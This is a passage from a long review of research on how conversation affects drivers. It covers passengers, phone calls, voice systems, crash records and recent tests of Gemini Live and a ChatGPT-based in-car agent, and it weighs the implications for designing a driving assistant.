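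Unlike a phone partner, however, a passenger sits beside the driver, speaks to them directly, and would be hurt in a real crash. A team including John Gaspar and Arthur Kramer at the University of Illinois tested whether seeing the road was what mattered. College-age drivers dealt with merging traffic and unpredictable cars in a simulator under four conditions: alone, with a passenger, with someone on a hands-free phone, and with someone on a hands-free phone who could also see live video of the road and the driver's face.

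According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Talking While Driving Safest With Someone Who Can See What You See*, an ordinary phone call more than tripled the likelihood of a collision compared with driving alone. Letting the other person on the call see the road by video cut collisions by 40 to 50 percent, to about the same level as with a passenger. When something unexpected happened, partners who could see the road stopped talking or pointed out the danger.

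This is probably the most useful result for designing an agent, because the person on the video link was doing a job that software could do. But if a phone call triples collisions and video halves that number, the driver still has at least one and a half times as many collisions as she would alone. Passengers helped drivers find their exits and remember road signs, but drivers still had significantly fewer collisions with nobody to talk to.

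The follow-up by Gaspar and colleagues gave remote partners a worse view. Sixty younger and 60 older adults, in pairs of similar age, took part in drives through junctions where traffic came from the left and right. The video showed only the road straight ahead, so video partners couldn't see the cars that mattered most. They still mentioned traffic more often than partners on an ordinary phone did. Drivers on an ordinary phone also waited longer before pulling out than drivers with a video partner or a passenger, and older drivers benefited from video as much as younger ones.

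The researchers treat the longer wait as a sign of slower decisions, though it could also be caution. The type of conversation did not affect how often drivers took a second look in the other direction as they turned. Gaspar and colleagues suggest that a remote partner may only need to know that the driver is approaching a junction. An agent could get that from the car's map, without a camera.

### When passengers don't help

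Other evidence is less favorable to passengers. In *Simulated Driving Performance is Worse with a Passenger than a Simulated Cellular Telephone Converser*, Rivardo, Pacella and Klein (2008) compared an ordinary passenger with a "blind" one, who stood in for a phone partner without the phone. People drove worst with the ordinary passenger, and no worse with the blind passenger than with no passenger. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that the conversation topic (holidays) and the participants' casual attitude may have affected the results.

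That odd experiment is harder to set aside because Caird and colleagues also found, in a meta-analysis, that talking to a passenger impaired driving in similar ways to talking on the phone. On average, passengers' ability to see the road doesn't seem to have made them much safer to talk to.

The most likely explanation is that a passenger helps only if she watches the road and adjusts the conversation to it. Gaspar and colleagues make this point, citing work in which passengers who talked about other things were as distracting as people on the phone. Two friends absorbed in holiday stories may not be watching the road. Kramer adds that the most helpful passengers are adults who also drive. The average driver in the meta-analysis was 25, and if many of the passengers were just as young, some may have had little driving experience.

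How much a passenger appears to help probably also depends on the choice of test. A passenger can see a merge or an exit coming and stop talking several seconds beforehand, but she can't do that when the car ahead brakes without warning. The driver is then as likely to be in mid-sentence as during a phone call. An average that includes many tests of sudden reactions would therefore hide much of the benefit of a careful passenger. This would explain why passengers look best in experiments with exits and merging traffic, although nobody designed those experiments to test the idea.

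None of these experiments randomly assigned some partners to pause and others to keep talking. Partners who could see the road went quiet and also gave warnings, so either could have prevented the collisions. Making an agent go quiet is easier than making it give useful warnings, which requires it to recognise hazards in time. If most of the benefit came from warnings, an agent that only goes quiet will do less good than the video partners did.

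Fitting an agent with a camera won't make it safer if it talks just as much as before, like a passenger who keeps telling holiday stories.

### Older voice systems

Between 2013 and 2015, David Strayer's group at the University of Utah also tested drivers who were talking to machines. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to American motoring clubs, paid for the work. The group combined results from the laboratory, a simulator and real roads to rate each activity's cognitive load from 1 (driving with nothing else to do) to 5 (driving while memorising words and checking sums).

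*Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2015) summarises the earlier rounds. Radio and audiobooks were not very distracting, and conversations with a passenger or on a hand-held or hands-free phone were moderately so. Hearing messages read aloud, with no chance to reply, rated about the same as a phone call (category 2), and composing replies aloud raised the rating to category 3. The system that took the replies made no mistakes, because an experimenter was secretly typing in what the driver said. A human voice was no less demanding than a synthetic one.

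The 2014 version of Apple's Siri rated above 4. Drivers didn't look at or touch the phone, but two crashed in the simulator while using Siri. The researchers blame its unreliability. Siri could respond differently to what seemed to be the same command, and a driver who made a mistake in a message had to start again.

The ratings for messages are hard to reconcile with the finding that the audiobook was harmless. Both tasks involve listening, and the students who heard the audiobook knew that a quiz was coming. People may treat a message addressed to them as something to act on, and begin planning a reply even when they can't send one. If so, a list of restaurants for the driver to choose from is probably more like a message than an audiobook.

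*Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2014) found that in-car voice systems varied widely in how much they distracted drivers. Toyota's Entune had a distraction rating of 1.7, and drivers needed about 20 seconds to place a call and 22 to choose music. Chevrolet's MyLink rated 3.7, and the same tasks took about 29 and 43 seconds. The six systems ranked in the same order by distraction as by how often interactions went wrong. Systems with fewer errors did better even when they required more steps. Simple commands, such as changing the temperature, were about as distracting as an audiobook. The foundation advised carmakers above all to shorten tasks, and also to limit menus to four or five items.

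The 2015 study was the largest, with 257 drivers aged 21 to 70 and ten new cars. The drivers followed a 2.7-mile loop through a residential part of Salt Lake City. They used voice commands to call contacts, dial numbers and tune the radio while doing the detection response task with a small red light. They then took the car home for five days to practise and came back to repeat the test. The ten systems' scores averaged 3.34 and ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. Older drivers found the same tasks considerably more demanding than younger drivers did. Practice helped, but the tasks that were hard on the first day were still relatively hard after a week.

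### After the talking stops

The study's best-known result, reported by Strayer and colleagues, is that drivers remained impaired for up to 27 seconds after a task ended. Carrier Management (2015) reports that the impairment lasted more than 15 seconds even with the least distracting systems. At the study's speed limit of 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 300 metres in 27 seconds.

A plausible reason is that the driver, having watched the road with half her mind, needs time to rebuild her situation awareness.

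This matters to an agent deciding whether to speak, because the risk continues after it stops talking. In the earlier illustration, each five-second stretch of road has a 5 percent chance of becoming demanding, so a five-second answer has a 5 percent chance of overlapping with a demanding stretch. If the driver is also impaired for the next 15 seconds, the chance rises to about 19 percent. Several short remarks spread over a minute could be worse than one longer one, since the driver might never fully recover in between.

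Talking at red lights also carries some risk. In the same Carrier Management article, AAA's president, Marshall Doney, warned that the distraction can persist after the light turns green. An agent that delivers messages while the car is stopped should finish well before the car moves again.

The 27 seconds is the upper end of the range and followed tasks in which people often had to struggle with a rigid system for half a minute, so it should not be treated as a constant. The effect of a single sentence that needs no reply may fade much sooner. The figure also comes from the detection response task, so it may not apply to braking.

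### Voice against touchscreen

One comparison partly supports going back to the screen. In a 2017 study of infotainment systems in real cars, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that voice commands took drivers' eyes off the road less than any other method, but placed more overall demand on drivers than the touchscreen, knobs and buttons in the middle of the dashboard. All the methods placed very high demand on drivers. In a 2019 fact sheet, the foundation added that tasks took longest by voice.

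An overall score treats different kinds of demand as interchangeable, though they may not be. A driver looking at a screen can't see a child step into the road, while one dictating a message at least has her eyes on the road. The billboard experiments show, however, that she may not take in what she is looking at. The voice systems of that period also misrecognized speech and required exact phrases, so their scores are weak evidence about a newer agent that understands ordinary speech.

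In *Touchscreens in Motion*, a University of Washington study, Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 16 people tap targets on a tablet in a driving simulator, in some conditions while also repeating numbers they had heard a few seconds earlier, to add mental load. Using the screen increased their average distance from the centre of the road from 0.355 to 0.406 metres, or about 14 percent. The paper's abstract puts the increase at 41.9 percent, and the university's press release says that drivers drifted 42 percent more often. That figure matches the rise in the standard deviation, which measures how much the drivers differed from one another, so it overstates the average effect.

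The spoken number task did not affect lane keeping, but it slowed tapping and shortened the average look away from the road from 1,207 to 889 milliseconds. The share of looks longer than two seconds fell from 16 percent without the number task to 7 percent with its hardest version. NHTSA's test allows 15 percent, so on this criterion the mentally overloaded drivers appeared safer than the others. Shen and colleagues rightly say that fewer long looks did not mean safer driving.

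*A Framework for Adapting In-Car Touchscreen Interfaces to Driver Behaviors* (Hwang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study by the same group, in which 12 drivers counted backwards aloud in sevens while using a screen. Counting slowed their selections by 16 to 20 percent, depending on the layout, and made them look back and forth more often. One driver said the counting "took all of my attention". The drivers' steering again stayed the same.

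Neither experiment tested a voice interface, so they can't show whether voice or touch is safer. They do suggest that combining the two is a bad idea, because an agent that keeps talking while the driver searches the screen for a button will probably make the search take longer.

### What simulators and set tasks leave out

The unchanged steering in the Washington studies is weak evidence that mental load is harmless. The researchers told drivers to put safe driving first. The 2025 study also had no other cars or pedestrians to react to, so it could not show whether mental load slows reactions, the main harm found in the phone experiments.

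The 179-millisecond delay in the phone experiments, by contrast, may be longer than it would be in a sudden stop on an ordinary road. The car ahead braked 32 times in ten miles, so drivers learned to watch its brake lights. The previous section described evidence that mental load delays responses to expected brake lights more than it delays braking in a real emergency.

In nearly all these experiments, drivers also couldn't choose when to talk. In the Utah simulator the call lasted for the whole drive, and on the road in Salt Lake City an experimenter gave out each task at a fixed point on the route. In everyday life a driver can wait for a quiet stretch, break off mid-sentence or decide not to call. Laboratory results probably exaggerate the harm for people who do that. But the volunteers were alert and knew that someone was watching, and the road study admitted only people with clean driving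 records, who first had to pass a defensive driving course. A tired driver on a familiar route may do worse.

The finding most likely to hold outside driving is that a partner who can see the task is safer to talk to if she adapts to it. In operating theatres and cockpits, people also need to stop talking when the work gets difficult. A surgeon absorbed in an answer might look straight at a monitor and fail to take in the reading, as the students did with billboards. Shen and colleagues expect their touchscreen results to extend to surgeons, pilots and factory operators, but they tested only drivers. Figures such as the 27 seconds were measured with particular systems on a particular road and should not be applied to a cockpit.

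## Crash records and filmed everyday driving

If conversation slows drivers as much as the experiments suggest, people who talk on the phone while driving should crash more often. Police reports are a poor test of this. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* counts 404 fatal crashes in the United States that year in which police reported phone use as a distraction, but the figure includes all phone use, such as texting, and misses any use the police did not learn about. Researchers have instead used phone records and cameras in people's own cars. Phone-record studies suggest that using a phone makes a crash about four times as likely, while camera studies suggest that talking adds little or no risk.

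### Phone records

In *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions* (1997), Redelmeier and Tibshirani obtained the phone bills of 699 drivers in Toronto who had been in a collision that damaged property but injured nobody. They used a case-crossover design, comparing each driver's phone use in the 10 minutes before the collision with her use in the same 10 minutes of the previous day. Her age, eyesight and temperament were the same on both days, so they can't explain a difference.

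Of the 699 drivers, 170 had used the phone just before the collision, 37 had used it in the earlier period, the day before, and 13 had used it in both. Drivers who did the same thing in both periods don't help to compare the two. That leaves 157 who phoned only before the collision and 24 who phoned only the day before, a ratio of 6.5. But a pilot survey found that 35 percent of drivers had not been driving in the earlier period, which would make phoning at the wheel look rarer than it was. Redelmeier and Tibshirani divided by 1.5 to correct for this and got a relative risk of 4.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 3.0 to 6.5.

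McEvoy, Stevenson and colleagues (2005), in *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance*, repeated this analysis in Perth, Australia, with 456 drivers whose crashes had sent them to hospital. They asked the drivers whether they had also been driving at the same time of day one, three and seven days earlier, and used only the periods when they had as comparisons. Drivers had used a phone before 9 percent of the crashes and in 3 percent of the comparison periods. The odds ratio was 4.1 (2.2 to 7.7).

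Neither study showed that hands-free phones were safer than hand-held ones. In Toronto the relative risk was 5.9 (2.9 to 24.0) with hands-free phones and 3.9 (2.7 to 6.1) with hand-held ones, and in Perth the odds ratios were 3.8 (1.8 to 8.0) and 4.9 (1.6 to 15.5). The intervals are too wide to show which type was worse. Holding a phone while driving was illegal in Perth, so McEvoy and colleagues didn't ask drivers which type they had used on the day. Instead, they assumed every call was hands-free if the car contained a hands-free device.

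These results are limited evidence about the effect of conversation, because phone records don't distinguish talking from handling the phone. A driver who crashed while dialling would count the same as one who crashed while talking, provided the call connected. The Perth study also counted text messages that drivers sent. Only 6 percent of its drivers had phones with voice activation, so drivers probably handled the phone to make or answer most of the "hands-free" calls.

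The timing is uncertain too. About 39 percent of the Toronto drivers phoned the emergency services after the collision. If the recorded time of a collision was a few minutes late, the call for help would appear to have come before it. Redelmeier and Tibshirani had consistent times from different sources for only 231 collisions. For the rest, they used the earliest time on record to guard against this error. The estimate was similar for collisions with exact times (4.0) and inexact times (4.5).

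Redelmeier and Tibshirani's estimate rose only from 4.3 to 4.7 when the window before the collision was shortened from 10 minutes to one. This is odd if only the call itself is dangerous. The average call lasted 2.3 minutes, so many calls in the 10-minute window would have ended well before the collision, and excluding them should have raised the estimate steeply. Timing errors of a few minutes would hide such a rise. A cause that outlasts the call would also hide it. For example, being late for a meeting might make someone both phone ahead and drive badly. A case-crossover design removes lasting differences between people but not passing moods, and they name emotional stress as a possible cause of both calls and crashes.

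Calls wrongly recorded as coming before the crash are unlikely to explain the whole effect. In Perth, 40 drivers had used a phone before the crash, compared with about 14 expected from the comparison periods. For errors to explain the difference, about 26 of the 40 would have to be mistakes, even though McEvoy and colleagues checked the records against the drivers' own accounts and reclassified doubtful calls as having come after the crash. The finding that using a phone is risky looks sound, but phone records can't show how much of that risk comes from talking.

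### What the cameras recorded

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put cameras and sensors in people's own cars and record their driving for weeks or months. They can then see whether a driver was dialling, reaching or just talking when something went wrong.

In *Distracted Driving and Risk of Road Crashes Among Novice and Experienced Drivers* (2014), Klauer, Guo and colleagues did this with 42 newly licensed teenagers and 109 experienced drivers. For the teenagers, dialling a mobile phone multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 8.32 (2.83 to 24.42), and reaching for one by 7.05 (2.64 to 18.83). Klauer told Insurance Journal that talking on the phone had not raised the risk for either group (*Cell Phone, Other Distractions Greater Threat to Teen Drivers*, 2014).

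*The Impact of Hand-Held and Hands-Free Cell Phone Use on Driving Performance* (Fitch, Soccolich and colleagues, 2013) is the most useful study for judging hands-free talk because it combined video with phone records. It followed 204 drivers for an average of 31 days each. All of them had said they talked on the phone while driving at least once a day, and they spent about a tenth of their driving time doing so. The researchers found 342 safety-critical events (crashes, near-crashes and milder conflicts in which someone had to act to avoid a crash) and compared them with 2,308 randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving.

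Drivers were talking on the phone, and doing nothing else with it, in 28 of the events and 259 of the ordinary stretches, a ratio of 0.108. They were only driving in 154 events and 1,068 ordinary stretches, a ratio of 0.144. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.75 for talking. A value above 1 would mean that talking was more common before the events than in ordinary driving.

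| Activity | Events | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, any phone | 28 | 0.75 (0.49–1.15) |
| Talking, hand-held | 13 | 0.79 (0.43–1.44) |
| Talking, headset or other portable hands-free device | 9 | 0.73 (0.36–1.47) |
| Talking, hands-free system built into the car | 6 | 0.71 (0.30–1.66) |
| Looking at or handling a hand-held phone | 29 | 1.73 (1.12–2.69) |
| Finding, reaching for or answering a hand-held phone | 10 | 3.65 (1.67–8.00) |

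In over half of the hands-free calls that the researchers reviewed on video, the driver also handled a phone, for instance to dial or hang up. Drivers with hands-free systems therefore often took the risk that those systems were meant to remove.

The largest project of this kind, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in six American states. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined its recordings of rear-end crashes and near-crashes. Texting had an odds ratio of 5.6 (2.2 to 14.5), and handling portable devices in general had an odds ratio of 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2). Talking on the phone had an odds ratio of 0.1 (0.01 to 0.7), and none of the crashes happened during a call. It is hard to believe that conversation makes drivers ten times safer, but the result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that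 it makes them four times more dangerous.

### Too few crashes, and the wrong kind

Small numbers explain part of the conflict. The estimate for built-in systems, the closest match to an agent in a car, is based on six events, and its interval runs from a 70 percent fall in the odds to a 66 percent rise. That range is consistent with a modest harm but not with a fourfold increase in the odds.

Most of those events were near-crashes, which researchers include because real crashes are rare. In a near-crash, someone avoids the collision. If distracted drivers are less likely than attentive ones to do so, counting mostly near-crashes will understate the danger of distraction. Guo, the statistician on Klauer's study, told Insurance Journal that mixing crashes and near-crashes gives conservative estimates and that "the true risk is probably higher than indicated." SWOV, the Dutch institute for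 road safety research, also warns that near-crashes may bias the results.

Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, avoided the problem by analysing 905 crashes from SHRP 2 and no near-crashes. Drivers talking on a hand-held phone had about twice the crash odds of alert, sober drivers doing nothing but driving. This is the best evidence from cameras that talking might be harmful, but it concerns hand-held phones, and estimates from the same project that adjust for other differences, such as what else the driver was doing, don't show the increase. The National Academies' analysis is also evidence against Guo's view, because none of its crashes involved a call, so leaving out the near-crashes would have made talking look even safer.

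The kind of crash may matter more than the number of crashes. The National Academies' result covers only rear-end events, which make up about 30 percent of all crashes. Under the cognitive control hypothesis, mental load should do the least harm in these events, because braking is automatic when the car ahead is rapidly getting closer. Load might do more harm at junctions, where drivers have to notice a red light or judge a gap, and the National Academies suggest that a strong benefit in rear-end events could mask this harm.

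An average crash risk can hide a danger that arises only in some moments. Suppose that a quarter of all crash risk arises in demanding moments, and that talking doubles the risk then but lowers it by 40 percent the rest of the time, perhaps because a driver on a call isn't texting. The overall risk is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.95 of what it would have been without talking. A study would report that talking is harmless, although it doubled the risk in the moments when an agent most needs to be quiet.

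### What cameras can't see

Video shows that a driver is talking but not how hard she is thinking. Researchers who rely on it count a dull chat and a divorce negotiation alike, and they count a silent driver who is brooding over a quarrel as merely driving. If thinking hard is dangerous, both errors would push the odds ratio towards 1 but not below it. FMCSA, the US agency that regulates truck safety, had researchers analyse voice recordings from trucks to measure the workload of a conversation, which is a better approach than only noting whether the driver is talking.

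*The Effects of Cognitive Executive Load on Driving Crashes and Near-Crashes*, a Virginia Tech thesis, sorted secondary tasks by the kind of demand they make. It found higher odds of a crash or near-crash when drivers did two mentally demanding tasks at once than when they did one, but only among young drivers. An average over all ages could therefore miss the effect.

The choice of comparison also matters. The average driver is often eating, reaching for something or looking at a phone, so somebody on a hands-free call could be as safe as average but less safe than if she were only driving. In the SHRP 2 recordings, mainly mental tasks taken together showed no extra risk relative to all driving but a significant rise relative to ideal driving. The choice of comparison isn't the full explanation, though, because Fitch and colleagues compared talkers with people who were visibly doing nothing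 else and still got 0.75.

### Do drivers make up for the distraction?

The usual explanation for the conflict is that drivers adjust their behavior to compensate. Monk and colleagues, who use hands-free calls as a low-risk benchmark in their test of Gemini Live, write that drivers may leave more distance to the car ahead, drive more slowly, or pause the conversation when driving gets complicated.

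The filmed data show little sign of this. Fitch and colleagues compared each phone task with a 20-second stretch that began 30 seconds before the driver picked up the phone. Drivers mostly didn't slow down to talk. They left more room when texting and drove more slowly when browsing, but those samples were small. At junctions, drivers looked around properly in 35 percent of cases while talking and 38 percent without the phone, a difference that could be due to chance.

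A roadside count suggests that drivers on the phone do something worse than fail to compensate. Strayer and colleagues watched 1,748 drivers arrive at a residential four-way stop. Of the 110 who were on the phone, 75 percent failed to stop properly, compared with 21 percent of the others. But the two groups were different people, and drivers who use the phone may be more likely to roll through stop signs even when they aren't on it. Fitch's comparison doesn't have this weakness, so it deserves more weight.

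Easy driving conditions alone can't have produced the protective effect, because the National Academies found it after closely matching the ordinary stretches to the events. Drivers may still choose easier moments to talk. *Risk factors of mobile phone use while driving in Queensland* surveyed Australian drivers and found that those who said demanding conditions would make them regulate their phone use were less likely to report hand-held conversations, but these are self-reports. On film, another car was close behind in 12.3 percent of the stretches when drivers were talking and 6.2 percent of the comparison stretches. One would not expect this if drivers saved their calls for empty roads, though they may have fallen behind the traffic or been phoning in a queue at the lights.

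None of these studies measured whether drivers stopped talking when the road got difficult, so pausing is the least tested part of the explanation. It is also the most plausible part, because drivers in the simulator said less to passengers when driving got harder.

Another idea is that a call keeps tired drivers awake. This fits earlier studies, which found a protective effect mainly among long-haul truckers, but not SHRP 2, where drowsiness was rare both in the events and in ordinary driving.

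The National Academies prefer an explanation based on where drivers look. People who crashed into the car ahead had typically glanced away just before it began to slow. Most of these glances were shorter than 2 seconds, so the drivers were more unlucky than reckless. During phone calls, drivers looked away from the road ahead about as often as at other times, but mainly at the mirrors or through the left and right sides of the windscreen, and hardly ever at another secondary task. Drivers use such glances to follow the traffic, and the car ahead stays nearer the centre of their view. If this explanation is right, phone calls protect drivers only by keeping them from doing something more dangerous.

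This explanation would reconcile much of the evidence. The experiments compare a talking driver with one told only to drive, and test her with a hazard she might meet once a month. The camera studies compare her with ordinary drivers, who look at their phones. The explanation does not account for Fitch's 0.75, but that figure has an upper limit of 1.15 and may be due to chance. The most defensible reading is that hands-free talk adds little to the average risk of driving, that handling a phone adds a lot, and that the risk of talking in a demanding moment is still unknown. Fitch and colleagues recorded only 13 unexpected events, too few to test whether talking slowed drivers' reactions, the main harm found in the laboratory.

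### Replaying crashes with different glances

Because crashes are rare, NHTSA funded a way to learn more from each one. Jenness, Boyle and colleagues (2020), in *In-Vehicle Voice Control Interface Evaluation*, took 34 rear-end crashes and 190 near-crashes from SHRP 2 and asked what would have happened if the driver had been using a voice system.

They kept the recorded movements of the car in front but replaced the original driver's braking with that of a simulated driver, who looked away from the road in the same pattern as a real person doing a voice task. The patterns came from two groups of nine people, one at the University of Washington and one at Westat, a research company, who had used their voices to tune the radio or enter destinations, sometimes with the help of a screen. The car ahead began to brake at a random point in an 80-second window, and the simulated driver watched the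 road during any part of the window the task didn't fill.

The simulated driver responds to looming. Once the image of the car ahead is growing at 0.0065 radians per second or more, he brakes after a delay that depends on its rate of growth, G:

delay in seconds = 1 / (80 × G) + 0.2

If a driver is watching when the image reaches that rate, he brakes 2.12 seconds later. If he is looking at a screen and looks back when the rate has reached 0.02, he brakes after only 0.83 seconds, but by then the cars are closer together. The researchers ran about 480,000 of these simulations, and 12.6 percent ended in a crash.

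They then left out 27 events in which even a fully attentive simulated driver would have crashed. Among the remaining events, the riskiest task was about twice as dangerous as the safest, while the riskiest person was about ten times as dangerous as the safest. Some people habitually take long glances, and in a group of nine, one or two of them can dominate the result. The Washington group took more long glances than the Westat group and had far more simulated crashes. The results of testing a voice system on nine people may therefore depend more on who those people are than on the system.

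In the Westat data, tasks done purely by ear led to almost no crashes, largely because the simulated driver reacts to what he sees as if he had nothing on his mind. The result is therefore not strong evidence for voice. Jenness and colleagues mention earlier reviews in which phone conversation added about a quarter of a second to reaction times, but their formula measures only the danger of looking away and has no term for mental load.

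Other simplifications make the totals unreliable. The simulated driver never slows down or waits for a better moment to start a task, which probably exaggerates the risk. Most of the recorded events happened at low speed, which may understate it. Jenness and colleagues therefore present their figures as relative risks. The safest inference for an agent is that anything it puts on a screen will be much more dangerous for some drivers than for others.

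### When the caller is an agent

The reassuring results come from phone calls between people, which drivers can largely control. A driver decides whether to dial and whether to answer. If she stops talking mid-sentence to join a motorway, the other person will usually wait or ask whether she is still there. Nobody has shown that this control keeps calls safe, but if it does, talking to an agent that gives the driver less control could be more dangerous.

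An agent that speaks first takes away the driver's choice of when to talk. If it treats silence as a failure to hear, it will repeat its question when the driver has gone quiet to deal with traffic. An agent may also be present for the whole journey, and the more it talks, the more often it will be talking when the driving is demanding. The drivers that Fitch and colleagues filmed were on the phone for only a tenth of their driving time, in calls that averaged four minutes.

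However, an agent could remove the danger that shows up most clearly on film. A driver who can place, answer and end calls without touching or looking at anything avoids the reaching and dialling that accompanied over half of the hands-free calls. She loses that benefit if she has to tap the screen to wake the agent or read a list it displays.

Drivers' control over calls is also a reason not to apply these odds ratios to other work. A driver can put off a call until the road clears, but a pilot on final approach can't put off the landing so easily, and a surgeon has to deal with bleeding when it starts. To be as undemanding as a considerate caller, an agent would let an unanswered question drop and leave the user to raise the subject again.

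## Experiments with language-model agents at the wheel

There is little direct evidence about how talking with a language model affects drivers, and all of it is recent. Studies of phone calls and older voice systems provide only indirect evidence. The two main experiments in which participants drove are a road test of Gemini Live and a simulator study of an agent built on ChatGPT. Other researchers have studied whether conversation can keep a tired driver alert, and one team tested this with a language model in a car that was driving itself.

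### The Gemini Live road test

Monk and colleagues recruited 32 drivers around Bowie, Maryland. They excluded six for reasons that included driving ability, leaving early and equipment failure, although, according to the paper's abstract, all 32 completed the tasks. The drivers were aged 18 to 60 and already used a voice agent at least three times a week. They drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer on public roads for a little over an hour. The route avoided highways, had few stop signs or traffic lights, and had a top speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The researchers chose start times when traffic would be light.

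While responding to the buzzes of the detection response task (DRT), the drivers did five things:

- followed a map on the car's screen for five minutes, with spoken directions switched off;
- talked to an experimenter on a hands-free call, for about a minute and a half at a time;
- asked Gemini Live for something that needed only one answer, which took about 35 seconds;
- had a longer conversation with Gemini Live, with at least two rounds of back-and-forth, which took just over two minutes on average;
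- did a hard memory task, in which they judged whether sums were correct and memorised a word after each one.

The map stayed on the screen throughout. For the calls and the agent, drivers could choose their own topics or use suggested ones.

| | Buzzes missed | Average look at the screen | Average time between looks | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 10.8 s | 16.5 s |
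| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 9.8 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini Live, one answer | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 3.9 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini Live, longer conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 7.4 s | 10.1 s |
| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 19.1 s | 13.3 s |

Drivers missed 50% more buzzes during a longer conversation with Gemini Live than when they only followed a map. This increase was about three-fifths as large as the one from a memory task, in which they checked sums while memorising words. The miss rate during the conversation was almost identical to the rate during a phone call and reliably lower than the rate during the memory task.

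Drivers did slightly worse with the single question. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, its miss rate did not differ reliably from that of the memory task. Asking one question could therefore be as hard as the memory task, but the result doesn't show that it is, since the gap was still nearly eight percentage points. A short exchange may well be more intense than a long one because the driver spends a larger share of it tapping the screen and working out what to ask.

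Load did not rise over the first 14 turns or six minutes of conversation, after which there were too few data to tell. Drivers missed about as many buzzes late in a conversation as at the start. However, drivers stopped whenever they were satisfied, so the six-minute conversations probably came from people who found them easy. Exponent, the consulting firm that ran the study for Google, takes the result to suggest that longer interactions do not become more distracting. That may be true of each minute, but a driver who talks for six minutes is under the same load for three times as long as one who talks for two.

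### What the glances show

The average glance at the screen was well under the 2-second limit for every kind of task. The hardest task, the memory test, produced the shortest glances and the longest gaps between them. Judged by glances alone, it would seem the safest task, so short glances are poor evidence that a conversation leaves a driver with attention to spare. The researchers coded only whether a driver was looking at the screen, so drivers probably spent some of the time between glances looking at things other than the road.

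The total time drivers spent looking away from the road is harder to interpret. Only the single question passed NHTSA's 12-second test. The longer conversation averaged 10.1 seconds but failed because too many drivers exceeded 12 seconds. Both the conversation and the phone call met the carmakers' 20-second limit.

Monk and colleagues reply that the total matters less if drivers watch the road between glances for at least the 6 seconds needed to rebuild situation awareness. This is a reasonable defence of the longer conversation, where drivers watched the road for an average of 7.4 seconds between glances, but the single question fails this test, with an average of 3.9 seconds. Each way of using Gemini Live therefore passes only one of the two tests, and the paper reaches its favourable conclusion by judging the single question on the total and the longer conversation on the time between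 glances.

The single question passed the 12-second test largely because the exchange was short. Drivers spent 16 percent of the exchange looking at the screen, compared with 5.5 percent of the time when they had only the map. Some of this looking came from the taps needed to start the agent, so an agent that starts and stops by voice should reduce it.

Glance lengths also don't measure how quickly the eyes move. Fujita Health University's *How Talking Slows Eye Movements Behind the Wheel* describes laboratory experiments in which people were slower to start moving their eyes to a target, reach it and settle on it when they were talking. Listening had no such effect. The delays were subtle, and the task was not driving, but a driver with glances of normal length could still be late to look at a car pulling out.

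### Do the results support safe deployment?

Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support the safe deployment of conversational agents in cars. They argue that talking to Gemini Live is about as demanding as a hands-free call, and that studies of filmed everyday driving have not found that such calls make crashes more likely.

The first step depends on the DRT, which is poor at separating tasks of middling difficulty, according to the paper itself. Even if the test were perfect, the true gap between the longer conversation and a phone call could be five or six percentage points in either direction, based on the paper's statistics. Drivers' opinions don't settle the comparison either. Eleven disagreed that Gemini Live took the same mental effort as a call, and six of those thought it took more.

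The second step assumes that the evidence on calls also applies to an agent, which may give drivers less control than a call does. That evidence is unclear about demanding moments.

The crash evidence somewhat weakens the case against the agent. Calls also raised the miss rate by half, so if calls really are safe, a rise of that size doesn't by itself show that Gemini Live is dangerous. Drivers in the study also had to talk when told to, according to the paper. In everyday use they could wait for a red light or a quiet stretch of road, so the experiment may have overstated the burden of using the agent.

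In other ways the experiment was less demanding than ordinary driving. When a learner driver stopped abruptly in front of the test car, the experimenter paused the conversation until the participant was ready to go on. The researchers could also replace a trial with a practice trial if traffic was unusually difficult or the driver made a mistake, such as missing a turn. That is reasonable for measuring average load, but a missed turn may be a result of distraction, and distraction is most dangerous in difficult traffic. The experimenter in the back seat also noticed trouble on the road and stopped the conversation, which a safe agent would have to do by itself in ordinary driving.

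Google paid for the study, helped plan it and had a say in the decision to submit it for publication. Two of the five authors work there, and one of them, Gregory Fitch, led the study of 204 filmed drivers that supplies some of the evidence on calls. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper reports the unfavourable ones in full. Google's interest shows more in the choice of a phone call as the benchmark. Gemini Live looks harmless by that comparison, but the same data could have supported a warning that drivers using it missed half again as many signals as they did with the map. Exponent also says the version of Gemini tested was designed to encourage extended conversations, which is the opposite of what a driver in traffic needs.

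The study gives a useful estimate of the mental load Gemini Live places on experienced users on slow, quiet roads. It doesn't support conclusions about safety, because it didn't measure how well people drove or how fast they reacted to hazards.

### Steadier driving with ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) measured driving and got a result they had not expected. They put 40 people (average age 24) in a simulator that moved with the car. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes, in varying order. Every drive included four staged incidents, such as a child stepping into the road, a car cutting in or another driver honking from behind.

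One drive had no agent. On another, a scripted agent made a sympathetic remark after each incident. On the third, an agent called CARA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, made the same remarks but would also talk about anything once the driver said "Hey, CARA". A human operator triggered the scripted remarks for both agents, so the main difference between them was whether the driver could have a conversation with the agent.

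| Standard deviation of | No agent | Scripted agent | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
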